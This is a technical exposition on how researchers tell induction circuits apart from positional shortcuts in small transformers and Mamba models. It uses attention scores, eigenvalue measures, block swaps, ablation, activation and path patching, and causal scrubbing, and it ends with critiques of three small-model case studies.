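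The eigenvalue measure uses the weights instead. Multiplying the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices gives a matrix M, which shows how much attending to each token changes every token's logit. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens v raises the logits of that same mixture. The measure is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, and it also runs from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, it correlated well with the copying test.

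A high value means that the head copies on average, but not necessarily for every token. For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens and M has rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4), the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the measure is 1, its maximum. But attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1.

Another eigenvalue measure checks for the link between the two heads of the circuit:

1. For each head in an earlier layer, measure how strongly it attends to the previous token in ordinary text.
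2. Multiply the weights along the path through that head into the candidate's keys. The resulting matrix gives the change in attention score for every combination of current token and predecessor of the source token.
3. Add up these matrices, giving more weight to the heads that attend more to the previous token.
4. Take the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries. The diagonal entries are the cases where the current token and the predecessor are the same.

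An induction circuit should produce a large positive sum, which there is no reason to expect from a fixed-offset head. The measure isn't defined for heads in the first layer, and it doesn't detect links that pass through an MLP, as in the model of Gibson and colleagues.

### A head that always looks seven back

When a sequence repeats every 8 tokens, an induction head should attend 7 positions back. A fixed-offset head with k = 7 always attends there, so it gets a perfect score. If it also copies the token it attends to, it passes the copying test and meets the full behavioural definition of an induction head.

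| Head | Period 8 | Period 9 | Period 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always looks 7 back | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always looks 24 back | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction head | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A score measured only at the training period can't distinguish a fixed-offset head from an induction head. Measuring the score at other periods can tell them apart, unless the head infers the period from the input.

The problem is less serious for a model trained on text. Repeats in text occur at many distances, so a head that always attended 24 tokens back would rarely be useful, and training is unlikely to produce one. If a head in such a model scores well on repeated blocks of 25 random tokens, a fixed offset is probably not the reason. In a model trained on a single period P, however, the offset P − 1 is always right. The standard test also resembles that model's training data, so a head may score well just by attending at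 the fixed distance it learned. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) supports this reasoning for rotary position encodings (RoPE). It shows that the positional behaviour attention learns depends on which distances between tokens matter in the training data.

High scores are not fully reliable for models trained on text either. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* gives an example from research on how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Two heads called name movers, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, were in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying, as were two heads that the research classified as induction heads. All four meet the behavioural definition of an induction head, but they have different roles in that task.

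### Positional and symbolic heads

A more direct way to separate the two explanations is to reorder the earlier tokens and see whether the attention follows them. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions based on this idea. Let L(xᵢ, i, xⱼ, j) be the attention score, before the softmax, from the vector xᵢ at position i to the vector xⱼ at position j. Keep the query fixed and let π be any reordering of the earlier positions.

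- The head acts positionally if L(xᵢ, i, x_π(j), j) = L(xᵢ, i, xⱼ, j). Each position keeps its score whichever vector is there.
- The head acts symbolically if L(xᵢ, i, xⱼ, π(j)) = L(xᵢ, i, xⱼ, j). Each vector keeps its score wherever it goes.

Both conditions must hold for every reordering and every earlier position. They describe a head's behaviour on one input, so the same head can act positionally on some inputs and symbolically on others.

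A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every earlier position the same score. Let a(k, j) be the score that vector k would get at position j, so the real scores are a(1, 1), a(2, 2) and so on. If the head is positional, a(j, j) = a(k, j), because replacing the vector at position j doesn't change the score there. If it is also symbolic, a(k, j) = a(k, k), because moving vector k doesn't change its score. So a(j, j) = a(k, k) for any two earlier positions, and attention over those positions is uniform. The query's own position can still get a different weight.

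Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version, which they call the exclusion principle. Let D_pos be the average squared change in the scores when vectors are exchanged and positions stay fixed, and D_sym the average squared difference when each vector takes its old score as the prediction for its new position. Then

variance of the scores ≤ D_pos + D_sym.

If both averages are 0.01, the standard deviation of the scores is at most about 0.14, so most of the attention weights can differ only modestly. A head that attends sharply to one earlier position must clearly violate at least one of the conditions.

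### Scoring a head by swapping blocks

Real heads seldom meet either condition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues score how close they come. They divide the input into blocks, swap two of them, and compare the head's average attention to each of the two places before and after. These averages are (d₁, d₂) before the swap and (d₁′, d₂′) after it. The positional score is the cosine similarity between (d₁′, d₂′) and (d₁, d₂). The symbolic score compares (d₁′, d₂′) with (d₂, d₁), which is what the averages would be if attention moved with the blocks. Both scores are averages over many swaps, with more weight on swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention.

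Suppose a head's average attention to the two blocks is 0.8 and 0.1 before a swap. If the averages become 0.1 and 0.8, the symbolic score for that swap is 1 and the positional score is about 0.25. If they stay at 0.8 and 0.1, the symbolic score is about 0.25 and the positional score is 1. A head that gives both blocks equal attention before and after the swap gets 1 on both scores, so a high symbolic score alone isn't evidence that the head uses content.

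High scores on both measures are also normal before training. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked the scores in a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer. Both started high because attention was close to uniform. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads involved had become clearly positional or symbolic. The model needed both kinds of head for a task that involved following numbers that gave distances, but only symbolic heads for one that involved following matching letters.

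The letter task doesn't require a previous-token head, because each token already pairs a letter to match with a symbol to retrieve. A purely symbolic model of this task is therefore not evidence of an induction circuit. In a standard induction task, the circuit should contain one positional head (the previous-token head) and one symbolic head.

### Applying the test to the induction circuit

The previous-token head in an induction circuit is positional, since it is a fixed-offset head with k = 1. Finding a positional head therefore doesn't show that a model uses a positional shortcut. Researchers have to test the head that retrieves the answer.

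The choice of what to move also matters. In the input "cup red fox ten cup", the last "cup" is the query and "red", at position 2, is the target. There are at least three ways to rearrange it:

- exchange the vectors at positions 2 and 4 just before they enter the head;
- swap the tokens "red" and "ten" in the prompt and run the model again;
- swap the pairs "cup red" and "fox ten" in the prompt and run it again.

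| Head | Exchange vectors | Swap single tokens | Swap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | stays | stays | stays |
| Fixed-offset head, k = 3 | stays | stays | stays |
| Induction head | moves | stays | moves |
| Later head in pointer arithmetic | stays | stays | moves |

Swapping single tokens makes an induction head look positional. When "ten" is swapped into position 2, "cup" still comes just before it, so the head still attends to position 2. The vector entering the head at that position contains information about the preceding token, and this information doesn't move with a swapped token. Urrutia and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2025 experiments on language models by swapping blocks that each contain a complete fact, such as "Alice likes the color Red". On repeated random tokens, researchers need blocks that keep the matching token and its successor together.

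Swapping pairs in the prompt and exchanging vectors give different results when a model uses pointer arithmetic. The later head's query already contains the position to look near, so when researchers exchange vectors but keep the query fixed, the head attends by position. Swapping pairs in the prompt changes the query, which moves the attention. The pair swap is therefore better for detecting whether the model matches tokens at all, while exchanging vectors helps show which head does the matching.

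Even an exact symbolic result doesn't show that a head compares tokens. The definition of "symbolic" keeps the query fixed, so it also includes a head that attends to whatever follows a fixed trigger. Researchers therefore need to change the query too. If the last token becomes "fox", an induction head should attend to "ten", which followed "fox" earlier in the text.

An induction head can be both symbolic, attending by token content, and positional, attending by token order. It needs both when a token has several earlier copies and the model must use the latest. Urrutia and colleagues prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that no purely positional or purely symbolic head can solve such a task. A head with two rotary frequencies can, using one to compare content and the other to give more weight to recent positions.

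### What rotary frequencies add

Rotary encodings rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to position, with a different frequency for each pair. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, the fastest pairs turn full circle about every six or seven tokens and the slowest about every 60,000. The fast pairs are sensitive to small differences in distance, while the slow ones barely change between neighbouring positions and so are better suited to comparing content.

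Urrutia and colleagues calculated both scores separately for each frequency, using prompts with 256 names and favourite colours. In Gemma 2, low frequencies tended to act symbolically and moderately high ones positionally. The highest frequencies often scored high on both measures, as expected if attention at those frequencies was nearly uniform. Heads in early layers were generally more positional and those in late layers more symbolic. This order across layers fits the induction circuit, but many other mechanisms could produce it.

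One-layer models trained with only one frequency couldn't learn to copy from a position given by number if the frequency was too low, or to retrieve an item by its label if it was too high. In the 2026 experiments, the average angle in the second layer was about 0.8 radians per token for the number task and 0.0027 for the letter task. If the query and key vectors have length 1, the best position's score can exceed its neighbour's by at most 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle per token. This limit is 0.30 for the number task and less than 0.000004 for the letter task, so the smaller angle is almost useless for selecting an exact position.

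*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* finds that a wider range of relevant distances in the training data favours lower frequencies, so a model trained on an induction task with a single period should favour higher ones. A previous-token head should also favour high frequencies, because it needs to select an exact distance. High-frequency attention in an early layer is therefore consistent with both an induction circuit and a shortcut.

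### Important heads with low scores

A head with a low induction score can still be important. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to compare items in a hidden ranking of seven. The input listed each pair of neighbours in the ranking, in both orders, with each pair followed by a label showing which item ranked higher. The model then saw one of those pairs again and had to give its label. It could find the earlier copy of the pair and copy the label that followed.

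The model had previous-token heads in its first layer and apparent induction heads in its second. For each second-layer head, the researchers measured "induction strength", the attention to the correct label minus the average attention to the incorrect ones. Induction strength rose sharply as the loss fell. But when they removed the second-layer heads one at a time, removing head 4, which had low induction strength, caused a large drop in accuracy, and removing any other head made little difference.

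Geerts and colleagues then kept only head 4 and one other second-layer head at a time, and accuracy rose with the other head's induction score. The high-scoring heads did seem to perform the matching, but several could do it, so the model could lose any one of them. The researchers suggest that head 4 routes information the other heads use. Their experiments removing heads don't identify that information, and heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, so head 4 may instead supply something the model combines with their outputs to produce the answer.

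The same architecture showed no induction circuit after training on linear regression, in which the model must infer a linear rule from examples. Attention was spread over many positions and heads, yet the model could now rank pairs it had never seen compared. These attention patterns are evidence against an induction circuit, but they don't show how the model got its answers.

A model can produce an exact answer by combining several heads whose attention is diffuse. In the two-head form of elimination, neither head gives the target position more than one eighth of its attention. A researcher looking for a single head that attends strongly to the answer would not find one, even though the model scores 100%.

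Attention weights also don't show the size of the vectors a head copies. If a head gives the start token a weight of 0.9 but the value vector there is close to zero, the tokens sharing the remaining 0.1 can determine nearly all of the head's output. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects for this, but not for differences in how much later parts of the model use the result.

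A head may also match something other than identical tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then made another line break more likely. The paper's induction score, calculated on ordinary text, counts only literal repeats, so it misses this match. The paper also describes a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An attention map labels each position with its token, but a head can also use information that earlier layers have written there.

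## Interventions on a model's internal activity

To check whether a model uses the information an attention head retrieves, researchers change an activation (an intermediate vector or number that the model computes) and see whether the prediction changes.

### Ways to intervene

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Researchers can set its output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or replace it with its output on a randomly chosen input. If accuracy falls, the model depended on that component. Ablating either head should ruin performance both in an induction circuit and in the two-head form of elimination, where the heads are in the same layer and never exchange information. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show which of the two mechanisms the model uses.

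*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablates the head with the highest induction score in each of eight small open language models, all of which scored at least 0.869. Ablating these heads hurt copying clearly more than ablating random heads in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage or more. An MLP can't compare tokens at different positions, so a large drop in copying doesn't show that the ablated component does the matching.

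Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Researchers usually run the model on an input, then on the same input with one token changed, and copy the activation at one place in the network from the first run into the second. If this restores the right answer, the activation carried the information that changing the token had removed.

In an interchange intervention, researchers also replace an activation with one from another input, but they use a hypothesis about what the activation represents to predict the new output. Suppose a model reads "fox cup red ten fox cup" and researchers replace the retrieving head's query at position 6 with the query from an input that ends in "red". An induction head should now attend to position 4, just after "red", and the model should predict "ten". A fixed-offset head should still attend to position 3, and the model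 should predict "red".

Path patching replaces an activation only along chosen routes. A previous-token head's output reaches a later head's queries, keys and values, as well as the final logits, and researchers can replace it in the input to the keys alone. In an induction circuit, this should redirect the later head's attention, while replacing it in the input to the values alone should have much less effect. Path patching therefore tests the link between the two heads, which ablating them one at a time doesn't.

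### Deleting the positional embeddings

Deleting the positional embeddings is a poor test for a positional shortcut, because accuracy will probably collapse whether the model uses a shortcut or an induction circuit. A fixed-offset head needs positions to find its source, and the previous-token head in an induction circuit usually needs them to find the token one place back.

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer attention models on associative recall, the key-value retrieval task. At width 256, accuracy was 100% with absolute position embeddings and 5.62% without them. Their other experiments indicate that the models with position embeddings used induction, so the drop in accuracy without them was not a sign of a shortcut.

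Success without position embeddings is also ambiguous, because the causal mask can supply position information. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that without a mask or position embeddings, attention treats the other tokens as an unordered collection. With a mask, position 3 can draw on three tokens and position 4 on four. If every input begins with a unique start token and a head attends evenly, the start token gets a weight of 1/3 at position 3 and 1/4 at position 4, so the head's output encodes the position.

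*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that a separately trained predictor can estimate absolute positions from the hidden layers of these models, and that this information appears within the first few layers. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* constructs a three-layer transformer that performs induction without positional encoding. The first layer recovers the position numbers, the second attends to the previous token, and the third does the matching. A model could also use the recovered positions for a shortcut.

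The mask seems to be an imperfect substitute for positional encodings in practice. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on data in which some positions mattered more than others. Models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned to favour either end of the sequence, while models with only the mask could learn to favour the beginning.

Researchers could learn more from a narrower deletion that removes positions only from the queries and keys of the head that retrieves the answer, leaving the previous-token head alone. A head that looks back a fixed distance could then no longer find its source token, but an induction head could still find the token marked "preceded by cup". This is easiest to do in models that supply positions only to queries and keys. If a model failed the task after this deletion, that would still not prove it had used a shortcut, because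 the later head in pointer arithmetic also needs positions.

### Restoring one position at a time

Arora and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how different architectures solve associative recall. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. The earlier C is the key, 3 is the value, and the last C is the query. The actual inputs had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and the models had two layers. The experiment has three steps:

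1. Run the model on the original input and save its activations.
2. Replace the key with a different token, so that nothing in the list matches the query, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the run with the changed key, but restore the saved vector at one position between the two layers.

The value token is the same in both inputs, so restoring its vector can bring back only what the first layer had moved there from the key. If this brings back the answer, the first layer had linked the key to its value, which is the first half of induction. If restoring the query's vector brings back the answer instead, the information had already reached the query position by the end of the first layer. If restoring the key's vector brings it back, the second layer must do the rest of the task.

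The table gives the average probability that models of width 256 assigned to the right answer. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that takes less compute.

| Model | Original | Key changed | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
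| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

Guessing among the 32 values in the list would be right about 3% of the time, so changing the key removed nearly all the useful information. That drop is evidence against copying by position, since a head that copies from a fixed offset would copy the same value whatever the key was. Mamba's 90.3% is a full recovery because it matches the model's score on the original input.

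The attention result fits an induction circuit well. Only attention could have moved the key to the value position, and the second layer then used it there. But the test alone doesn't show which component moved the key. The Based model gives the same pattern, although it moves the key with a convolution instead of a previous-token head.

The Mamba result could mean that the first layer retrieved the answer, or that it found only the location of the match and left the second layer to retrieve the value. Tests of one-layer models favor the first explanation. A one-layer Mamba of width 256 reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version, so one layer is enough. Attention and Based models both failed with one layer.

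### Does Mamba use the same algorithm?

The short convolution in each Mamba layer normally covers four positions. When Arora and colleagues varied its width, accuracy rose sharply from width 1, which covers only the current token, to width 2, which also covers the previous one. Without the convolution, Mamba didn't learn the task.

Arora and colleagues then restored activations inside the layer, at the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten trained Mamba models that had learned something useful, the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the next key, F in the example. The state-space part, Mamba's running memory, then handled retrieval. They had first classified Mamba's method as direct retrieval, but concluded that Mamba performs induction, with both stages inside one layer.

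A convolution of width 2 can't reach from F back to C, so the models with that width presumably joined the key and value at the value's position, as in the circuit Koren and colleagues describe.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, had already reported that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm. They applied path patching to a Mamba with 130 million parameters, trained on ordinary text, using inputs of the form A B … A. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most, and the important information entered it one position after B. Replacing either A or B at the input to the convolution had a large effect. The convolution had therefore merged A and B at the token after B, as in most of the small recall models.

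The two papers largely agree about what happens inside Mamba. They seem to conflict because restoring vectors between layers treats each layer as a single step, which makes Mamba's method look like one-layer retrieval. Looking inside the layer reveals two steps, association and then retrieval. Mamba performs induction if the term means these two steps, but it can't if the term means a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer, because it has no attention heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative.

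Researchers disagree more substantively about whether Mamba needs the convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, report that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that its core is robust to removing the convolution. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) calls this a "learnability confound", meaning that a model may fail without a part because training becomes harder, even if the part isn't essential. This weakens the claim that convolutions are necessary, but it doesn't affect the interventions on finished models, because those models did use their convolutions.

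Okpekpe and Orvieto also argue that Mamba's training doesn't resemble the formation of induction heads, because its loss usually falls smoothly rather than suddenly. But the loss of their one-layer transformer did drop suddenly, even though that model never learned the task, so the shape of the loss curve is weak evidence for or against the formation of induction heads.

Arora and colleagues found a case where Mamba clearly doesn't need the convolution. They generated strings from a random grammar, so the distance between a key and its value varied. A Mamba of width 256 with no short convolution scored 93.4%, and now it was mainly restoring activity at the value position that recovered the answer. The model had learned induction across two layers. The attention models also tied keys to values in this task, although a previous-token head alone couldn't do so at varying distances. Recovery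 at the value position is therefore good evidence of induction in a broad sense, but not of the standard two-head circuit.

### How much the two-head diagram explains

Even when a model has both heads of the circuit, they may do more than the diagram shows. Redwood Research measured this with causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from another input. If the hypothesis is right, the model's performance should not drop.

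*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the test on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers selected tokens after which induction tends to help in web text. The model's average loss on predictions after these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two apparent induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

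The first hypothesis, following the standard diagram, was that the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, and their keys only on the previous-token head, which passes on only the previous token. Together these claims recovered 35%.

| What the hypothesis includes | Queries | Keys | Values | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diagram | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
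| Average effect of every first-layer head on nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Full output of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first addition helped because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector predictably. The induction heads had apparently learned to use the changed version. Adding three recent tokens let the heads match longer patterns, such as X A B … X A.

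The four heads in the next hypothesis were the previous-token head and three heads that attend to every copy of the current token. Including their full output recovered 91% but explained little about what they do. The researchers therefore treated the three heads as if they attended only to the current token. This changes their output very little, because every copy of a token has the same embedding in the first layer. The previous-token head did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it attended from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". With some of these exceptions included, the simplified hypothesis recovered 89%.

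In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues ran a second test on the same kind of model. They measured the absolute change in loss on every token, not just those where induction was likely to help. This is stricter because improvements on some tokens can't cancel out damage to others. In one passage containing "Newport Folk", the original model predicted "Folk" again after a later "Newport", but the text continued with "Jazz". The patched model was worse at induction, so its loss there was lower. That improvement would count in favour of the hypothesis in an average of signed changes, but it counts as a discrepancy when the changes are absolute.

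The standard diagram explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths through all the first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised this to 48.6%, and using a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Most of the remaining improvement came from recognising that one of the two heads also "parroted", meaning it copied earlier tokens that were generally likely to recur, whether or not the current token matched anything. Including the paths for this behaviour brought the total to 73.5%.

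In both tests, researchers found a previous-token head and matching heads, and most of the additions made the matching more elaborate. Neither test gave evidence that the model used a positional shortcut. But even when a model contains an induction circuit, the simple version of that circuit may account for only about a third of what the model's induction heads contribute.

### Retrieval by position or by content

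Patching can also test two explanations against each other, if the inputs are chosen so that each predicts a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this with lists of facts:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Counterfactual:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

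Researchers took the vector at the last token of the counterfactual input, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original input.

| What the inserted vector specifies | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| The second entry | jam |
| The entry containing "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

A circuit that matches the queried name, as induction does, should output "ale", while pointer arithmetic should output "jam". A fixed-offset head should still output "tea", because the question ends at the same position in both inputs. An output of "jam" isn't evidence of a purely positional shortcut, because the model must first find Ann by content to identify her entry as the second.

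If the patched model answers "pie", the inserted vector might simply contain that counterfactual answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the answer to "cod", which appears nowhere in the original prompt. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched at the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The vector at the usual layer therefore held a pointer rather than the answer itself, and the original prompt had no "cod" for it to point to. Such pointers are useful for questions like "Who loves pie?", because the causal mask prevents information about "pie" from reaching the earlier "Ann", so the model can't find "Ann" by searching for a name tied to "pie".

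The researchers found this mixture in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a Gemma 2 model with 20 entries in the list, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last entries, but accounted for only about 20% of cases in the middle. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's output distributions with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every entry was equally likely.

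How often a model chooses an answer by position, rather than through the queried item or a pointer, depends on its positional encoding. In September 2026, Enouen and Galhotra ran the same kind of test on 22 language models (*Shifting Mechanisms*). The ratio of answers chosen by position to answers chosen in the other two ways was at least 0.59 in every model that used the same rotary encoding throughout, and at most 0.53 in every model that varied its encoding between layers.

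Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. In two of them, half the layers were local, attending only within a window of 128 tokens.

| Design | Chosen by position | Chosen by queried item | Ratio | Order readable from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding in every layer | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% |
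| Half the layers local, rotary encoding in every layer | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 91.6% |
| Half the layers local, rotary encoding only in those | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 82.7% |

The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict an entry's place in the list from the model's activations. Removing the rotary encoding from the layers that attend to the whole input lowered this accuracy and halved the ratio, while limiting the window alone didn't reduce the ratio. The controlled comparison covers only one task and one model size. Still, it gives another reason not to treat a model trained without positional encodings as the same model minus its shortcuts, because removing the encodings also affects which mechanism the model learns.

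Evidence for a general circuit doesn't rule out a shortcut in the same model, because a model may keep a shortcut after learning something more general. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) follows a transformer that learned to trace variables through short programs, patching its activations at many points in training. Early on, the model relied on heuristics tied to particular lines. It later developed a general tracing mechanism that built on those heuristics rather than replacing them.

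### Where interventions mislead

Backup components can hide the importance of a head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), from DeepMind, reports that when researchers disabled one set of attention heads in a language model, other heads became more important. Ablation may then show little change even though the model normally relies heavily on the disabled heads. This could explain the weak results for GPT-2's induction heads, though nobody has shown that it does.

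*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* finds that other components compensate only imperfectly and noisily for an ablated head, and that perhaps 30% of this compensation comes from layer normalisation. Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size, so removing one head's output can enlarge the contributions of the others even if their own outputs stay the same. Ablating all the candidate heads together helps with redundancy. Path patching can also miss redundant heads. If five identical heads effectively determine an answer by majority vote, any three are enough to produce it, so a hypothesis that omits the other two still gets a perfect score.

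Unnatural activations cause the opposite error, making a component look more important than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 the text "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. Without intervention, the model completed this with another number 88.1% of the time. Replacing the activations of all the attention heads with those from a prompt containing a different number left the rate unchanged, but adding random noise to the heads' input reduced it to 26.9%. The noise had also disrupted the model's detection of a number in the text. For the same reason, replacing "cup" with another familiar token is safer than replacing it with noise or zeros.

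The result also depends on which token the experimenter replaces. In "fox cup red ten fox cup", changing "red" alters the prediction of both a fixed-offset head and an induction head, because both copy from that position. Changing the earlier "cup" disrupts only the induction head, which uses that token to find "red". But if the block appears four times, changing a single "cup" may have no effect on a working induction circuit, because it can match one of the other copies. The experimenter has to change every earlier "cup", or an induction circuit may be mistaken for a shortcut.

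## Three published case studies of small models

Three informal reports of individual projects describe small transformers that learned to continue repeated blocks, and each proposes an explanation of how they did it. Mooraj lists one as a personal project from February 2026, and the other two are posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two sites for discussing AI safety research. The reports include enough numbers to compare their explanations with others, and part of each explanation needs revising.

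### Perfect accuracy without a visible induction head

Mooraj's model has two layers, four attention heads, width 64 and an MLP of width 256. Each input was a block of 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 20, appearing four times in a row, as in the worked example above. The model reached perfect accuracy, which must mean accuracy on the repeats, because the first block is random and can't be predicted. But attention at the offset expected of an induction head stayed close to the uniform baseline, and heatmaps showed broad attention that favoured recent positions. Mooraj concludes that the model used a "position-dependent shortcut".

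The measurement may be off by one. It covers attention from position i to position i − P. If i is the query position, i − P is 8 positions back and holds the earlier copy of the current token, but an induction head attends to the token after that copy, 7 positions back. The formula is correct only if i is the target position.

An error of one position could hide an induction head completely. Suppose one of the model's eight heads, four per layer, is a perfect induction head and the other seven attend evenly to all positions. Average attention would then be about 0.18 at 7 positions back, three times the uniform baseline of 0.06, but about 0.05 at 8 positions back, slightly below the baseline.

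The heatmaps are better evidence because a sharp head would produce a visible diagonal line at whatever offset it used. If no head shows such a line, the model had neither a sharp induction head nor a fixed-offset head with k = 7.

Mooraj also tried three interventions. One removed the positional embeddings, which reduced accuracy to near chance. This would probably also happen in a model with an induction circuit, because the circuit's previous-token head needs position information.

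Shifting the sequences cyclically had no effect, and it couldn't have had one with this data, because each sequence is four identical blocks of 8 that fill the 32 positions exactly. A shift by three places turns every A B C D E F G H into D E F G H A B C, which is just another random block repeated four times. Any solution that works on ordinary test sequences, including a position map, therefore also works on the shifted ones.

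Random prefixes didn't reduce performance either. This result is more useful because it is evidence against a position map that always copies from the first eight positions, though a fixed-offset head and an induction circuit would both pass this test.

Elimination fits the attention patterns better than either of those explanations. When a block of distinct tokens repeats, the next token is always the one whose last appearance is furthest back. Suppose a head's attention falls by 20% with each step back. After a few repeats, the eight tokens in the block receive shares of attention ranging from about 24% for the current token to about 5% for the next token. The other 12 tokens in the vocabulary receive none. An MLP could, in principle, choose the token with the smallest share above zero.

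Such a head's attention would be diffuse and biased toward recent tokens, with only about 4% on the position 7 back, close to the uniform baseline. The head would also predict the first token of the second block correctly, which matching can't do.

The prefix test is some evidence against this explanation, because old prefix tokens would also have small shares and could cause mistakes early in the repeats. Several diffuse heads might also perform induction together.

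Changing one input would distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter follows the first block with a token from its middle, giving A B C D E F G H F, and has the model predict the next token.

| Solution | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Induction | G |
| Fixed-offset head, 7 back | B |
| Position map into the first block | B |
| Token seen longest ago | A |

The tokens and the query position both appeared in training, so a failure would be easier to interpret than a failure on longer inputs. For this model, the test is also better than changing the repeat period. On repeated blocks of nine distinct tokens, the token seen longest ago is still the right answer, so induction and this form of elimination would both succeed.

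### Copying and suppression with a period of six

The Alignment Forum author had taken up interpretability as a hobby about two months before writing the post. Each sequence in the task is a random block of six letters repeated four times, for a total of 24 letters. The author trained a one-layer model, a one-layer model with smeared keys and a two-layer model. All had four heads, no MLPs and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters.

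The author inferred each model's method from its attention patterns and the eigenvalue measure of copying. The description of the two-layer model is the least certain.

| Model | Letters it makes more likely | Letters it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | roughly the last 10, especially the nearest | the current one |
| One layer, smeared keys | the one 5 positions back | roughly the last 3 |
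| Two layers | the first occurrence of the next letter | the last 4 to 6 |

All three models suppress the current letter through the direct path from embedding to unembedding, where the copying measure is close to −1. In the smeared-key model, two heads that the author calls "anti-induction heads" also attend to the previous few letters and lower those letters' logits.

The two-layer model appears to suppress letters in two stages. Its first-layer heads write a signal against the last three or so letters into each position's vector. Its second-layer heads then copy these signals from recent positions, so the suppression reaches further back than it would with the first layer alone.

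The trained model uses partial elimination. The last five letters are usually wrong when the period is 6, and suppressing all of them would leave only one candidate from the block. The author suggests that elimination works here because four heads can rule out a large share of six letters, whereas a language model's heads could rule out only a tiny share of its vocabulary.

The direct path's suppression of the current letter is better explained as a correction for the copying heads, which raise the logits of letters in the input, including the current one. Given the letters in the block, the current letter is right about 4% of the time, while each of the other five is right about 19% of the time if they are all different. The paper's explanation is that a letter follows itself only once in 26 times, but in random blocks each of the other 25 letters follows it just as rarely.

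None of this solved the task. The smeared-key model had a loss of 1.24 nats per letter on new sequences, and the two-layer model had a loss of 1.40. (A loss of ln n nats is equivalent to choosing among n equally likely options.) No model can predict the random first block better than by guessing, at a cost of ln 26, or 3.26 nats, per letter. Even with perfect predictions on all the repeats, the average would be

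- 6 × 3.26 / 24 = 0.81 nats, if the model must predict all 24 letters;
- 5 × 3.26 / 23 = 0.71 nats, if scoring starts with the second letter.

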